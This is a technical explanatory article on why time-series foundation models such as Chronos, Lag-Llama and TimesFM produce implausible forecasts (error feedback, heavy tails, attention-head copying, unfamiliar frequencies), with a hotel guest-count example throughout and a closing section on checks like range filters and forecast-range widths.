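The original Chronos forecasts a year of monthly values one month at a time. It draws a value for the first month, adds it to the context, draws a value for the second month from the extended context, and so on. An error in the first month therefore becomes part of the input for every later month.

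The AR(1) also works this way, so feedback is not dangerous in itself. The danger depends on how much of an error each step passes on. Suppose the first forecast is 10 guests too high. If every later step passes on 80% of the error, it shrinks to less than 1 guest by month twelve. If every step passes on 120%, it grows to 74 guests.

In an AR(1), this factor is the coefficient φ. In a transformer, it depends on the context, because the attention weights do, so users can't read it from the model's parameters. A bad forecast also becomes part of the context. The network then has to continue a series that may be unlike any in its training data, and its response is hard to predict.

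Forecasting each horizon separately reduces feedback. The factor model in Carriero and colleagues' test does this, with one regression for next month, another for two months ahead, and so on. Forecasting in larger blocks also reduces feedback. Chronos-Bolt predicts 64 values at a time by default and adds them to the context before predicting the next 64. A forecast of twelve monthly values therefore involves no feedback, while a forecast of 512 hourly values takes eight rounds of prediction.

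### Heavy tails and averages

Models that draw random values sometimes use a distribution that produces extreme values fairly often. The Student-t distribution, for example, resembles the normal bell curve but puts more probability far from the centre. A parameter called the degrees of freedom, ν, controls how much more. The table shows the chance that a draw lands more than ten scale units from the centre.

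| Distribution | Chance of a draw beyond ten scale units |
|---|---|
| Normal | about 10<sup>−23</sup> |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 0.2% |
| Student-t, ν = 2 | 1% |
| Student-t, ν = 1 | 6% |

If the hotel's February distribution has a centre of 450, a scale of 20 and ν = 2, one draw in a hundred falls below 250 or above 650, and about one in ten thousand falls below −1,550 or above 2,450.

Developers choose a heavy-tailed distribution because real series sometimes jump, and a normal distribution gives large jumps so little probability that a few of them can dominate training. The heavy tails do little harm as long as the user looks at the median or a range such as the middle 90%.

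Extreme draws become a problem when someone averages the draws, as with the single draw of 45,000 that nearly doubled the hotel's February forecast. Taking more draws normally helps, but it helps less when the tails are heavier. With ν at 2 or below, the variance is infinite and the average settles slowly. With ν = 1 it never settles, and the average of a million draws is as erratic as a single draw.

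Feeding each prediction back into the model can make this worse. Suppose a model simulates 100 paths for the coming year and one starts 2,000 guests too high. If each step passes on 80% of the error, that path is only 172 guests too high by month twelve, and the average of all the paths is about 2 guests too high. If each step passes on 120%, the path ends up nearly 15,000 guests too high and raises the average by 149, even though the other 99 paths are reasonable. The median hardly changes in either case.

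### Does this explain Lag-Llama's errors?

Lag-Llama has all of these features. Its developers trained it to maximize the likelihood of future values under a Student-t distribution, and it generates forecasts step by step. Carriero and colleagues averaged its draws. In their test on 120 US series, it had the most extreme errors of any model. On its worst series, its error ratio (the relative RMSFE against the AR(1)) was 7.3. Heavy tails and averaging may explain these errors, but Carriero and colleagues did not test this hypothesis.

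Their results do rule out feedback as the main cause. The ratio of 7.3 comes from forecasts one month ahead, which don't use earlier forecasts. The worst ratio then fell to 4.8 at three months, 3.6 at six and 2.4 at twelve. It could fall without Lag-Llama's forecasts improving, because the AR(1)'s own errors usually grow with the horizon. If they grew with the square root of the horizon, as they do for a random walk, Lag-Llama's worst error stayed about the same size, whereas compounding errors would have made it rise steeply. The worst series may also have differed from one horizon to the next.

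Heavy tails could still be the cause, but results from the other models in the test suggest that a heavy-tailed output is neither sufficient nor necessary for large errors. The first generation of Moirai also includes a Student-t among the distributions it mixes, yet the worst one-month ratio for its large version was only 1.4. Tiny Time Mixers has no Student-t output, and its worst ratio was 3.0.

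Researchers could test whether averaging causes the extreme errors by rerunning Lag-Llama on the worst series and taking the median of the draws instead of the mean. If the errors remain, the centre of the network's distribution must be in the wrong place, and no summary of the draws can correct that.

### What design choices do to outliers

Better experimental evidence comes from *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025), which compares the original Chronos with Chronos-Bolt. The two models have the same underlying architecture and similar sizes and training data, so differences in their behaviour should come mostly from a few design choices. Chronos reads single values, sorts them into bins and learns to predict the right bin. Chronos-Bolt reads patches of 16 values, treats them as continuous numbers and learns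 to predict quantiles.

One experiment used series that jump between 0 and 1 to test how strongly each model's forecasts move towards a middle value when the future is uncertain. When the jumps followed a regular pattern, Chronos, Chronos-Bolt and Google's TimesFM all continued it in much the same way. When the jumps were random, TimesFM forecast values near the mean of 0.5 and Chronos-Bolt's forecasts moved towards the median, while Chronos forecast either 0 or 1.

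The difference comes from the training objective. A model that minimizes squared error does best by forecasting the mean, and one that minimizes absolute error does best by forecasting the median. Chronos minimizes cross-entropy, which for each training example is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct bin. This teaches it the whole distribution, including unlikely values.

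The cross-entropy also doesn't depend on how far a wrong bin is from the correct one. Suppose the model gives 99% to the correct bin for the hotel's February count. Its loss on that example is the same whether it puts the remaining 1% on the bin next door or on 9,000 guests. Training does discourage probability on values that never occur, because it leaves less for the values that do, but this effect is no stronger for far-fetched values than for near misses.

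Returning to the middle protects against out-of-range forecasts, much as a φ below 1 does. But it can also produce a poor forecast, such as 0.5 for a series that only takes the values 0 and 1.

Yu and colleagues then added outliers to a smooth wave and had the models forecast how it continued, repeating the experiment 30 times. When the outliers were few and fairly small, Chronos was the more accurate model, because its bins reduced the outliers' apparent size. Chronos-Bolt got steadily worse as the outliers grew. It uses a small network to turn numbers into vectors, and larger values get longer vectors, so one huge value can outweigh the rest of the context. In Chronos, each bin has its own learned vector, and the vector for a high bin is not necessarily longer than the others.

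Patch size also mattered. A special version of Chronos-Bolt with a patch size of 1 did better on the clean wave, but the standard version, with a patch size of 16, did better when there were many outliers, because long patches smooth out rapid fluctuations.

Chronos handled outliers well on average, but its errors varied more from one run to the next. When the context left it unclear whether the outliers were part of the pattern, Chronos sometimes forecast a new one. Similarly, in an artificial demand series with occasional random spikes, Chronos sometimes predicted a spike, while Chronos-Bolt generally did not.

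These experiments come closest to demonstrating how a usually accurate model can produce an occasional strange forecast. They show that the training objective and random sampling together can create spikes that a quantile model would leave out. But the contexts already contained spikes, so the experiments don't explain how a model reaches a level that the series has never approached. The smooth waves they use are also very different from economic data.

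### What one-pass models change

The newest models avoid several of these problems. Ansari and colleagues and Google Research report that Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 forecast the whole horizon in a single pass. According to the blog Build Fast with AI, earlier versions of TimesFM produced one patch after another, while TimesFM-3 fills in all the future patches together and outputs nine quantiles. The table compares five models.

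| Model | Feeds forecasts back | Draws random values | Range limited by bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chronos | After every step | Yes | Yes |
| Lag-Llama | After every step | Yes, from a Student-t | No |
| Chronos-Bolt | After every 64 steps | No | No |
| Chronos-2 | Not within 1,024 steps | No | No |
| TimesFM-3 | Not within a single pass | No | No |

A one-pass model doesn't feed early forecasts into later ones, so early errors can't spread that way. It also outputs the median directly, so there are no extreme samples to distort an average. And its training strongly penalizes wild forecasts, because the loss grows with the distance between forecast and outcome. The loss for a quantile q is q × (y − ŷ) when the outcome y is above the forecast ŷ, and (1 − q) × (ŷ − y) when it is below. For the median, q is 0.5, so if 450 guests come, a forecast of 460 gives a loss of 5 and a forecast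 of 45,000 gives a loss of 22,275.

That protection holds only for contexts like those in the training data. When the context is unfamiliar, nothing in the model's structure keeps the median near the series' past values. The model has no φ that the user could check, and it lacks even the loose limit that bins give the original Chronos. A one-pass model can in principle forecast any number unless the program clips its output.

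Scaling can still enlarge errors. If the hotel's context contains the mistyped 45,000, that entry inflates the scale by which the program multiplies the network's output, whether the network forecasts in one pass or in twelve. *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes the scaling in Chronos-2 as "robust", which usually means that a few extreme values have limited influence. This should reduce the problem, but a robust method can't distinguish a typing error from a real collapse like that of April 2020.

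The outer quantiles are harder to learn than the median. Chronos-2 outputs the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles to cover rare events better, but only one outcome in a hundred should exceed the 0.99 quantile, so even a large training collection contains relatively few examples that show where to place it. A wild value in an outer quantile matters to a manager who plans staffing for the busiest conceivable month, though not to one who plans around the median.

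TimesFM-3 has produced exaggerated forecasts of falling US interest rates. If it produced them in its usual single pass, neither feeding its own predictions back in nor drawing an unlikely random sample can have caused them. This suggests that implausible forecasts can occur without either.

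## Why does a model continue a series with the wrong pattern?

Scaling errors and feedback can push a forecast far out of range, but they don't readily explain why TimesFM-3 and two other models forecast declines for artificial series that had levelled off.

Nobody has traced those declines to a cause, but researchers have studied four ways a network can arrive at a wrong pattern. It may copy the wrong part of the context, or the series may contain a cycle unlike any in the training data. Information about the context may fade as it passes through the network's layers. Some networks also handle simple patterns, such as steady exponential growth, surprisingly badly.

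### Copying an earlier stretch

Copying earlier values is often a good way to forecast. The seasonal naive rule, which repeats the last seasonal cycle, is hard to beat on a regular series. A pretrained model can copy more flexibly by finding an earlier stretch of the context that resembles the latest values and repeating what followed it. Researchers call this context parroting.

A model that forecasts by copying what followed a similar stretch of the series goes wrong when the resemblance is accidental. Suppose a hotel normally has about 600 guests in October, but one year a trade fair raised the number to 850. If the latest months happen to resemble the months before the fair, the model may forecast 850 guests for the coming October, even though the hotel has had that many in only one October out of five.

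The copying takes place in the attention heads. Each layer of a transformer has several heads, and each computes its own set of weights. For the position to be forecast, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, and for every earlier position it computes a key and a value. It gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query and outputs the weighted average of the values.

Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, build on the fact that this is close to an old statistical method, kernel regression, which averages the outcomes of similar past cases. If all keys have the same length, the weight on position i is

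w<sub>i</sub> = exp(−‖q − k<sub>i</sub>‖² / 2τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(−‖q − k<sub>j</sub>‖² / 2τ)

Here ‖q − k<sub>i</sub>‖ is the distance between the query and the key, and τ controls how fast the weight falls as that distance grows.

Suppose three earlier positions lie at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9 from the query, and the guest counts that followed them were 410, 600 and 890. With τ = 0.5, the closest position gets 95% of the weight and the average is 419, so the head practically copies one past case. With τ = 50, the three weights are almost equal and the average is 627. Bao and colleagues call the first kind of head sharp and the second diffuse. A real head averages internal lists of numbers, not guest counts, but the arithmetic is the same.

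A sharp head can copy a whole stretch if it matches each new position with the one a fixed number of steps earlier. This appears as a diagonal band on a chart of the attention weights, and Bao and colleagues found such bands in both Chronos and Chronos-Bolt. Because keys rarely have equal lengths in practice, Bao and colleagues also derived a more general result, in which a head's sharpness depends largely on the matrix that combines its query and key calculations. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions, and a few very large ones are enough to concentrate the weights.

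The researchers tested whether sharp heads cause the copying by setting the output of selected heads to zero and rerunning the forecast. In their Chronos example, the model kept copying after they removed diffuse heads, but removing a single sharp head could stop it. This is better evidence than a chart of attention weights, because a head can put weight on a position without affecting the forecast. But it comes from example forecasts by one model, so it doesn't show how often sharp heads produce a wrong pattern.

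Removing the sharp head also made the forecasts significantly worse. So the same component seems to produce both good seasonal forecasts and unwanted copies, and developers can't simply delete it.

Many other heads were dispensable. Bao and colleagues ranked the heads in each layer by a property of the same matrix and removed those likely to matter least, along with some of the blocks that process each position separately. The table shows the effect on the GIFT-Eval benchmark. Toto is a pretrained forecaster from the monitoring company Datadog.

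| Model | Heads removed | Other blocks removed | Increase in MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toto | 29% | 0 | 3.5% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 28% | 6 | 4.2% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 28% | 2 | 6.1% |
| Toto | 43% | 0 | 10.1% |

The example forecasts kept the main seasonal pattern, even those from a version of TimesFM-2.5 with 51% of its attention heads removed. A fairly small part of each network seems to determine which cycle the forecast follows.

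A network can also impose a cycle without copying a stretch of the context. Bao and colleagues describe a "seasonality bias", in which a model tends toward a single frequency because of how settings such as the patch size interact with the context. Yu and colleagues showed one such interaction by joining a stretch of fast cycles and a stretch of slow ones in one context. In a version of Chronos-Bolt with a patch size of 1, the fast cycles appeared in the forecast of the slow ones. The standard patch size of 16 helped prevent this.

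When both cycles run at the same time, however, long patches let the slow cycle dominate the attention weights, and the network can lose the fast one, depending on how the two periods line up. Yu and colleagues found that a small change in the fast cycle could completely change the models' performance, so two contexts that look much the same on a chart can lead to very different forecasts.

### Cycles missing from the training data

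The hotel's yearly cycle takes 12 steps in monthly data, 52 in weekly data and 365 in daily data. A network that receives only the values, without dates, processes these as three different cycles. If its training series mostly repeated every 7, 12 or 24 steps, a 37-step cycle may be unfamiliar even if it is perfectly regular.

In *Frequency Matters*, Wang, Ennadir and colleagues (2025) call this kind of mismatch a spectral shift. They found that pretrained models were worse than models adapted to the domain at predicting how much people would play mobile games. Game data differ from most training data in many ways, so this result alone can't show that frequency caused the difference. The researchers therefore generated artificial signals, some in frequency bands the training data covered and some in bands it didn't. Forecasts were systematically worse in the bands missing from the training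 data.

An earlier paper, *Beyond Data Scarcity* (2024), reached a similar conclusion with older networks, including IBM's Tiny Time Mixers. Its experiments suggest that such networks may perform poorly on unseen frequencies "even on simple toy examples". Training on more frequencies can help, but the paper also describes frequency confusion, in which unrelated frequencies in the training data make a model less accurate on the relevant ones. Every network's test error rose as the researchers added frequencies, though sometimes only slightly.

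Even a familiar cycle can be hard to continue. According to *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models on Noisy Periodic Time Series* (2025), pretrained models can match or beat statistical methods when periods are limited in length and the data contain enough points per cycle. They get worse with longer periods, more noise, sparser sampling and more complicated shapes. Some of these difficulties would affect any method. For example, sixty monthly values cover five yearly cycles but only half of a ten-year cycle, so no forecaster could establish the longer cycle from the context.

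On real data, leading models handle ordinary seasonality well. In *It's TIME* (2026), a benchmark that groups series by features such as trend and seasonality, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 gained more on series with stable seasonal patterns than on those with unstable ones. Weaker models had no significant advantage over the seasonal naive rule on simple signals. The frequency problem is therefore more likely to matter for unusual data, such as player activity, than for monthly guest counts.

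Strong expectations about normal patterns may also make a model fragile. *TS-Fault* (2026) compared 21 forecasters on clean data and on data with deliberate faults. TimesFM had the second-lowest mean squared error on clean data, but it had the worst robustness ratio, which compares errors on faulty and clean data, at 555, followed by Chronos at 512 and Moirai at 366. The suggested explanation is that pretrained models rely on typical cycles, smoothness and joint movements, and can't recover when the faults change these, but the test didn't isolate that cause. Errors hundreds of times larger than on clean data also suggest that many values were far out of range, so the result is only partly about wrong patterns.

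### Losing the context inside the network

Each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every position. Later layers can use only the information about the context that these hidden states still contain. If information about a seasonal cycle fades from layer to layer, the final layer may produce a smooth, ordinary forecast that has little to do with the series.

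Zou, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of loss in *Investigating Hallucinations of Time Series Foundation Models through Signal Subspace Analysis*. They formally define a hallucination in zero-shot forecasting as a forecast whose dynamics differ from those of the context. Dynamics are the way a series moves over time, for example in a regular cycle or along a trend. By this definition, a forecast that moves the hotel's peak from August to February is a hallucination, whatever the actual counts turn out to be. Zou and colleagues found that such forecasts are associated with a loss of context information in the model's hidden states.

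Their method identifies the part of the hidden states that carries this information, which they call the signal subspace. As a simplified example, suppose a hidden state is (3, 4) and only the first number reflects the context. The squared length is 9 + 16 = 25, and the signal accounts for 9 of that, or 36%. Doubling the signal gives (6, 4) and raises its share to 69%. Real hidden states contain hundreds of numbers, and the signal can lie along combinations of them instead of in single entries.

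Zou and colleagues used the signal subspace to compute a measure of signal strength, which was a strong predictor of both hallucinations and forecasting performance. They also magnified the information in the subspace while the network was running, which reduced hallucinations and made the forecasts more accurate.

The intervention is the more important result. Weak signals and strange forecasts might occur together because some series are hard to forecast. If strengthening the signal makes strange forecasts rarer, loss of information is a more convincing cause. It is still not the only possible cause, because a stronger signal might make every forecast follow the context more closely, including those that had gone wrong for another reason.

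A definition based on dynamics may also misclassify some forecasts. A forecast that repeats the hotel's one-off trade fair might pass the test, because its dynamics do occur in the context. A flat forecast of pure noise might fail because it doesn't fluctuate as the noise does, even though a flat line is the best possible point forecast.

Bao and colleagues converted the hidden states of Chronos into provisional forecasts after each layer. The first layers often introduced impossible paths, such as ones that did not connect with the end of the context. The middle layers spread the probability over more values, and the last layer settled on a forecast. The deeper layers normally remove the impossible paths, but one that survived could also cause a strange forecast, even in a network that had kept all the information it needed.

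### Failing on simple patterns

*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on simple patterns, such as growth of exactly 2% a month, which should be easy to continue. It introduces SimpleTimeBench, a collection of 28 kinds of artificial series, including straight lines, staircases, exponential growth, various waves, random noise and random walks. Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto each received 208 values of every series and had to forecast the next 48.

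Chronos-2 did best overall and forecast many of the patterns well. The table shows its average error as a percentage of the error from always forecasting the average of the context.

| Pattern | Chronos-2's error |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 1% |
| Sawtooth wave | 3% |
| Square wave | 4% |
| Shrinking wave | 13% |
| Exponential growth | 24% |
| Wave with a steadily changing frequency | 106% |

When the series grew exponentially, it rose 1.9 times as far per step as the forecasts did. The developers of the original Chronos had already reported this weakness. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026) quotes them as saying that the model forecast linear trends accurately but struggled with exponential ones, and that it tended to underestimate trends when the context was short.

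Forecasting too little growth can be sensible. Exponential growth in real data usually slows eventually, so a network trained on real series may become more accurate on average by undershooting. But the test series showed no sign of slowing over 208 values, and a simple regression could have continued them.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues conclude that all three models are biased towards the historical average. Their evidence is the share of forecast values that miss in the direction of that average, which would be 0.5 for an unbiased model. Over the trends and cycles, Chronos-2 scored 0.69, Toto 0.66 and Moirai 0.80. But this measure doesn't account for the size of the miss. On straight lines, Chronos-2 scored 0.98 even though its forecasts were almost perfect. The forecasts of slow exponentials are better evidence of a bias large enough to matter.

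The researchers also tested leading indicators, which are series that move before the one to be forecast. For example, if every guest has to book exactly two months ahead and can't cancel, a forecaster can copy the next two months of guest counts from the bookings. In SimpleTimeBench, the second series was an exact copy of the target running 48 steps ahead, so it contained all the values to be forecast.

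Chronos-2 hardly used the indicator. On random walks, its error was 1.02 times that of the last-value rule when it had no indicator and 0.98 times when it had one. Copying the indicator would have brought the error to zero. Chronos-2 did reproduce the target almost perfectly when it was given the same values as a series known in advance, with no delay. It can evidently copy from one series to another at the same time step, but it failed to use the delay. This is surprising because Amazon had trained it on artificial series that included delayed relationships.

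Moirai and Toto appear to have done far worse, but their results are suspect. With the leading indicator, their error ratios on random walks rose from about 1.1 to about 5, and an unrelated second series raised them almost as much. On series that move between constant levels, the two models have identical ratios to two decimal places, 2.07 with an unrelated series and 2.25 with the leading indicator. Two separately developed networks are unlikely to fail in exactly the same way, so the cause may be a fault in how the experiment supplied the series or scored the forecasts. The results for Chronos-2 don't show this pattern.

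The problem also appears in real data. Two gauges on the Delaware River are about 100 miles apart, and changes in flow take roughly 14 hours to travel from the upstream gauge to the downstream one. Ghoroghchian and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters that they trained on the river data. Adding the upstream readings reduced DLinear's MASE from 8.82 to 6.69 and Chronos-2's from 7.16 to 6.74. DLinear improved much more, but their final errors were close because Chronos-2 started with a better forecast.

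In a second test, the researchers gave the models Nvidia's share price 16 days in advance. DLinear's MASE fell from 11.29 to 4.29, while Chronos-2's fell only from 10.56 to 9.90. No investor has such an indicator, but the test shows that Chronos-2 can miss a very useful relationship.

Further training, or fine-tuning, reduced some of these weaknesses. After training on exponential series alone, Chronos-2's percentage errors on them fell by more than half, so its scaling step doesn't make exponential growth impossible to forecast. After training on noise and random walks with leading indicators, its error ratio on random walks fell from 1.02 to 0.77. That is still far from zero, though longer training might have reduced it further.

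Training on all 28 kinds of series together brought median improvements of only about 1% to 5%, depending on the measure. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the architecture can't learn so many patterns at once, although they grant that longer training or other settings might help. They also state in the abstract that fine-tuning made the model worse at other basic patterns, but their detailed results give little support for this. The clearest damage came from training with leading indicators, which raised the relative error by 14% on a kind of noise with extreme outliers and by 3% on series with isolated spikes, but lowered it on most of the other series.

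### When is a flat forecast wrong?

A flat forecast looks like a failure to continue a series that moves up and down. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, observed this when they applied TimesFM and Chronos to the hourly returns (relative changes in price) of 1,000 US stocks. The forecasts were almost flat near zero and gave little indication of which stocks would do better, a combination the researchers call forecast collapse. It largely disappeared when the same models forecast trading volume for the same stocks.

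A nearly flat forecast can be correct. For example, suppose a stock rises or falls by exactly 1% every hour, and a model picks the right direction 52% of the time. The table gives the average squared error of three ways to turn this small advantage into a forecast.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 1% in the predicted direction | 1.92 |
| Always zero | 1 |
| 0.04% in the predicted direction | 0.9984 |

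The best forecast is only 4% as large as the actual returns. Forecasts that varied as much as the returns would have almost twice the error of a flat line.

The general rule follows from a short calculation. Measure the forecast ŷ and the outcome y as deviations from their averages, and multiply the forecast by a constant s. The mean squared error is then

s² Var(ŷ) − 2s Cov(ŷ, y) + Var(y)

This is smallest when s = Cov(ŷ, y) / Var(ŷ). At that value, the standard deviation of the scaled forecasts divided by that of the outcomes equals the absolute value of their correlation. In the stock example, the correlation is 0.04, which matches the 4% in the table. The correlation can't exceed the square root of the predictable share of the variance. If only 1% of the variance is predictable, even a perfect model's forecasts should have a standard deviation only a tenth as large as that of the outcomes.

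Pretrained models broadly follow this pattern. Wan and colleagues ran TimesFM and Chronos on 97 test configurations from GIFT-Eval and used simpler models to estimate how predictable each one was. Where the simpler models explained at least 30% of the variance, both pretrained models' forecasts varied about three quarters as much as the outcomes. Where the simpler models explained less than 5%, the forecasts varied less than 6% as much as the outcomes. For stock returns, the simpler models explained 0.44%.

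If a simple model can predict much of the movement in a series and a pretrained model still produces a flat line, the pretrained model has missed a pattern. A flat forecast for the hotel would be a fault of this kind, because the August peak is predictable. If simple models can't predict the movement either, the result is less conclusive, because a better model may find a pattern they missed.

Even for stock returns, flat forecasts can miss useful information. Wan and colleagues trained a small transformer on the returns by minimizing squared error. Across stocks, its forecasts varied only 2.7% as much as the returns, and their average correlation with the returns was 0.046. By the rule above, that correlation would justify roughly 4.6% as much variation, so the forecasts were somewhat too flat. When the researchers trained the same network to maximize the correlation instead, it rose to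 0.124. The original forecasts had therefore left out useful information about which stocks would do better, which was a more serious problem than being too flat.

The usual training objectives can miss this because they add up the errors of separate series, with no term for how the forecasts compare across series at the same moment. In an example with two series, Wan and colleagues keep the squared error at exactly 1.40 while the average correlation across the series ranges from 0.37 to 0.03.

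Maximizing the correlation alone puts no limit on the size of the forecasts, which varied 25 times as much as the actual returns. Wan and colleagues therefore combined the two objectives in a method called Calibrank. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.126 with the returns and varied 1.8 times as much. By the researchers' own rule, forecasts with that correlation should vary only about 13% as much as the returns, so these varied more than ten times too much. The researchers nevertheless describe the result as close to the target. The forecasts' squared error was over three times that of the nearly flat forecasts. An investor could use them to rank stocks but not to estimate the size of returns.

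Whether a flat line is a fault also depends on the rest of the predictive distribution. For a random walk, the best point forecast is the last value at every horizon, but the range around it should widen with the square root of the number of steps. If the range is 10 units wide after one step, it should be 40 after sixteen. A forecast whose range stayed at 10 would be badly overconfident, even though its flat median was right.

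The same caution applies to measures that reward forecasts for looking like the data, because a forecast with exactly the right mix of frequencies could still have every peak in the wrong place. *Biological Hallucinations in Time-Series Foundation Models* tested early versions of Chronos and TimesFM on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Their squared errors were comparable to DLinear's, but the mix of frequencies in their output differed from the real signal by up to 60% more than DLinear's did. The paper treats such output as plausible in general but inconsistent with how brains behave. Some difference from a noisy signal is unavoidable, because an accurate point forecast leaves out fluctuations that nobody could predict. DLinear's forecasts have the same limitation, so the extra difference may well reflect a real weakness in Chronos and TimesFM.

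## How can an implausible forecast be caught before the outcome is known?

A check made before the outcome is known can use only the context, the forecast itself, the model's earlier errors and known facts about the series. Such checks range from a one-line rule to a second neural network, and any of them can pass an absurd forecast or reject a sound one.

### Range rules

Economists ran into this problem in the 1990s, when they began to forecast with small neural networks fitted to one series at a time. Swanson and White (1995), in *A Model Selection Approach to Real-Time Macroeconomic Forecasting*, recall that in another paper of the same year, networks that fitted the past very well had occasionally produced "totally wild" forecasts of interest rate differentials. They had put an "insanity filter" on those networks. In the new paper, which covered nine US series such as unemployment and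 corporate profits, they found no unreasonable forecasts and did not use the filter.

Kock and Teräsvirta (2011), in *Forecasting performance of three automated modelling techniques during the economic crisis 2007–2009*, spell out the rule. If a model predicts a larger change over h steps than any h-step change in the data used to fit it, the forecaster discards the forecast and uses the last observed change instead. They credit Swanson and White with the description "replacing craziness by ignorance". Teräsvirta, van Dijk and Medeiros, in *Linear models, smooth transition autoregressions and neural networks* (2005), also used a filter of this kind. If the rule covers rises and falls alike, it rejects a forecast when

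|ŷ<sub>T+h</sub> − y<sub>T</sub>| > max<sub>t</sub> |y<sub>t+h</sub> − y<sub>t</sub>|

Suppose the hotel had 450 guests in December and 400 in January, and its largest one-month change in five years was 170. A forecast of 45,000 for February implies a change of 44,600, so the rule rejects it. The rule also rejects a forecast of 890, a normal number for August, because it implies a rise of 490. In both cases the rule repeats the last change, a fall of 50, and forecasts 350 guests. February usually has 450, so this forecast is poor, but it won't do much harm.

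The rule can't reject a forecast for changing too little, so a forecast of 400 guests for every month up to August would pass. The rule also doesn't account for the time of year. The hotel gains about 500 guests between January and August, so a forecast made in April, with 600 guests, could put November at 1,090 and still pass. But November is a quiet month, and the hotel has never had more than 930 guests. The rule would probably also have passed the declines that TimesFM-3 forecast for artificial series that had levelled off, because those series had changed by similar amounts while they were growing.

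Kock and Teräsvirta tested the filter on industrial production in eleven countries, over a period that began in July 2007 and included the financial crisis. They fitted networks to rolling twelve-year windows of monthly data and used several automatic methods to choose each network's components. The table shows the errors of forecasts twelve months ahead, relative to those of a linear autoregression, which is like an AR(1) but can use more past values.

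| Model | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Network chosen by QuickNet | about 3,000,000 | 1.149 |
| Network chosen by Autometrics | about 200,000,000 | 1.128 |
| Network chosen by the Marginal Bridge Estimator | 3.526 | 1.056 |
| Linear autoregression | 1 | 1.020 |

A single explosive forecast can produce ratios in the millions, and the filter removed such forecasts. It also replaced some of the linear model's forecasts, which made them 2% less accurate on average (last row). In Japan, where output fell and recovered sharply, the filter raised the twelve-month errors of three network versions by almost 4% when Kock and Teräsvirta fitted a separate model for each horizon. But it cut the linear model's one-month error for Japan by 22%.

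The false alarms can be much worse in a deeper crisis. In April 2020 US unemployment rose by 10 percentage points to 14.7%, far more than in any earlier month on record. Suppose an economist had seen the surge in unemployment claims and forecast 14%. The rule would have rejected this accurate forecast and replaced it with about 5%, by assuming that March's rise of less than one point would repeat.

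One such month also weakens the rule for years. With April in the data, the limit on monthly changes is 10 points, so the rule accepts any forecast for May between about 5% and 25%. With a rolling twelve-year window, the limit stays that high until 2032. A mistyped 45,000 in the hotel's records has the same effect, so users need to clean the context before they apply the rule.

In calmer times, false alarms are rare. Twelve years of monthly data contain 143 one-month changes. If the next change is equally likely to hold any rank among all 144, it has a 1 in 144 chance of being the largest. The filter would therefore reject about one forecast in twelve years from a forecaster who was always right. The rate is higher for forecasts a year ahead, because the same data contain only eleven twelve-month changes that don't overlap. This may be why the filter made the linear model less accurate at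 that horizon but not at shorter ones.

### Does the model's own uncertainty give warning?

Most current pretrained forecasters output a range as well as a central forecast, and an unusually wide range could be a sign of an implausible forecast. This sign is useful only if the model is roughly well calibrated, meaning, for example, that its 90% ranges contain the outcome about 90% of the time. An overconfident model's ranges are too narrow and contain the outcome less often.

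Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the calibration of five pretrained forecasters and two competitive baselines. The pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than the baselines and tended to be neither overconfident nor underconfident overall, whereas many other deep learning models are overconfident.

But calibration is averaged over many forecasts, so it can't show whether any single one is reliable. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 forecasts, and about 900 of its 90% ranges contain the outcome. Now replace five of the forecasts, chosen at random, with implausible ones that have narrow ranges, such as 45,000 guests with a range of 44,900 to 45,100. The expected coverage falls from 90% to 89.55%. A calibration test would be unlikely to detect so small a drop, even though these five forecasts are the ones a user most needs to catch.

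An alarm based on the width of the forecast range works when the model's uncertainty grows with its error. This happens with the mistyped 45,000, which inflates the scale and so stretches the model's quantiles as well as its central forecast. If the network's output in scaled units stays the same, a range that was 100 guests wide becomes more than 3,000 wide. The hotel's counts have never varied by more than about 530, so a manager who compares the two numbers will see that something is wrong.

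The alarm also sounds when a wide range is justified. In May 2020, a very wide range would have been sensible in a hotel forecast, and a narrow one should have worried the manager more. Wide ranges are also normal for series that jump often, such as demand for spare parts, so a fixed limit on width would reject a large share of the good forecasts for them.

For models that draw random values, users can also compare the mean of the draws with the median. A large gap, such as the one between 896 and 450 guests in the earlier example, is a sign that a few extreme draws are distorting the mean. This check takes little computation, but it misses errors that all the draws share. It also gives false alarms on lopsided series, such as sales of a part that sells in only one month out of ten, where the median is zero and the mean is not.

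### Why ranges for single months don't describe a path

A forecast for the coming year usually gives a separate range for each month. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, prove that these ranges can't answer questions about several months together. They also point out that an earlier version of the study by Adler and colleagues examined calibration only at single future steps.

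The same monthly forecasts can imply different probabilities for a total across months. Suppose the manager needs to know how likely two months are to bring more than 950 guests in total, and each month has an equal chance of 400 or 500. If the months always move together, the total is 800 or 1,000, and the probability is 50%. If they are independent, it is 25%. If one month is always high when the other is low, the total is always 900 and the probability is zero.

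The missing information is the dependence between the months. By a result called Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution splits into the separate distributions and a function, called a copula, that links them:

P(Y<sub>1</sub> ≤ y<sub>1</sub>, …, Y<sub>h</sub> ≤ y<sub>h</sub>) = C(F<sub>1</sub>(y<sub>1</sub>), …, F<sub>h</sub>(y<sub>h</sub>))

Here F<sub>k</sub>(y) is the probability that the value at step k is at or below y, and C is the copula. Infinitely many copulas fit the same set of per-step distributions, so a user who has only those distributions must choose a copula on other grounds.

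Checking each month separately can miss an implausible path. Suppose each month's range runs from 50 guests below the usual seasonal count to 50 above it. A path near the top of the range in January, near the bottom in February and near the top again in March stays inside every range, but it would look strange to a manager whose busy and quiet spells have always lasted several months.

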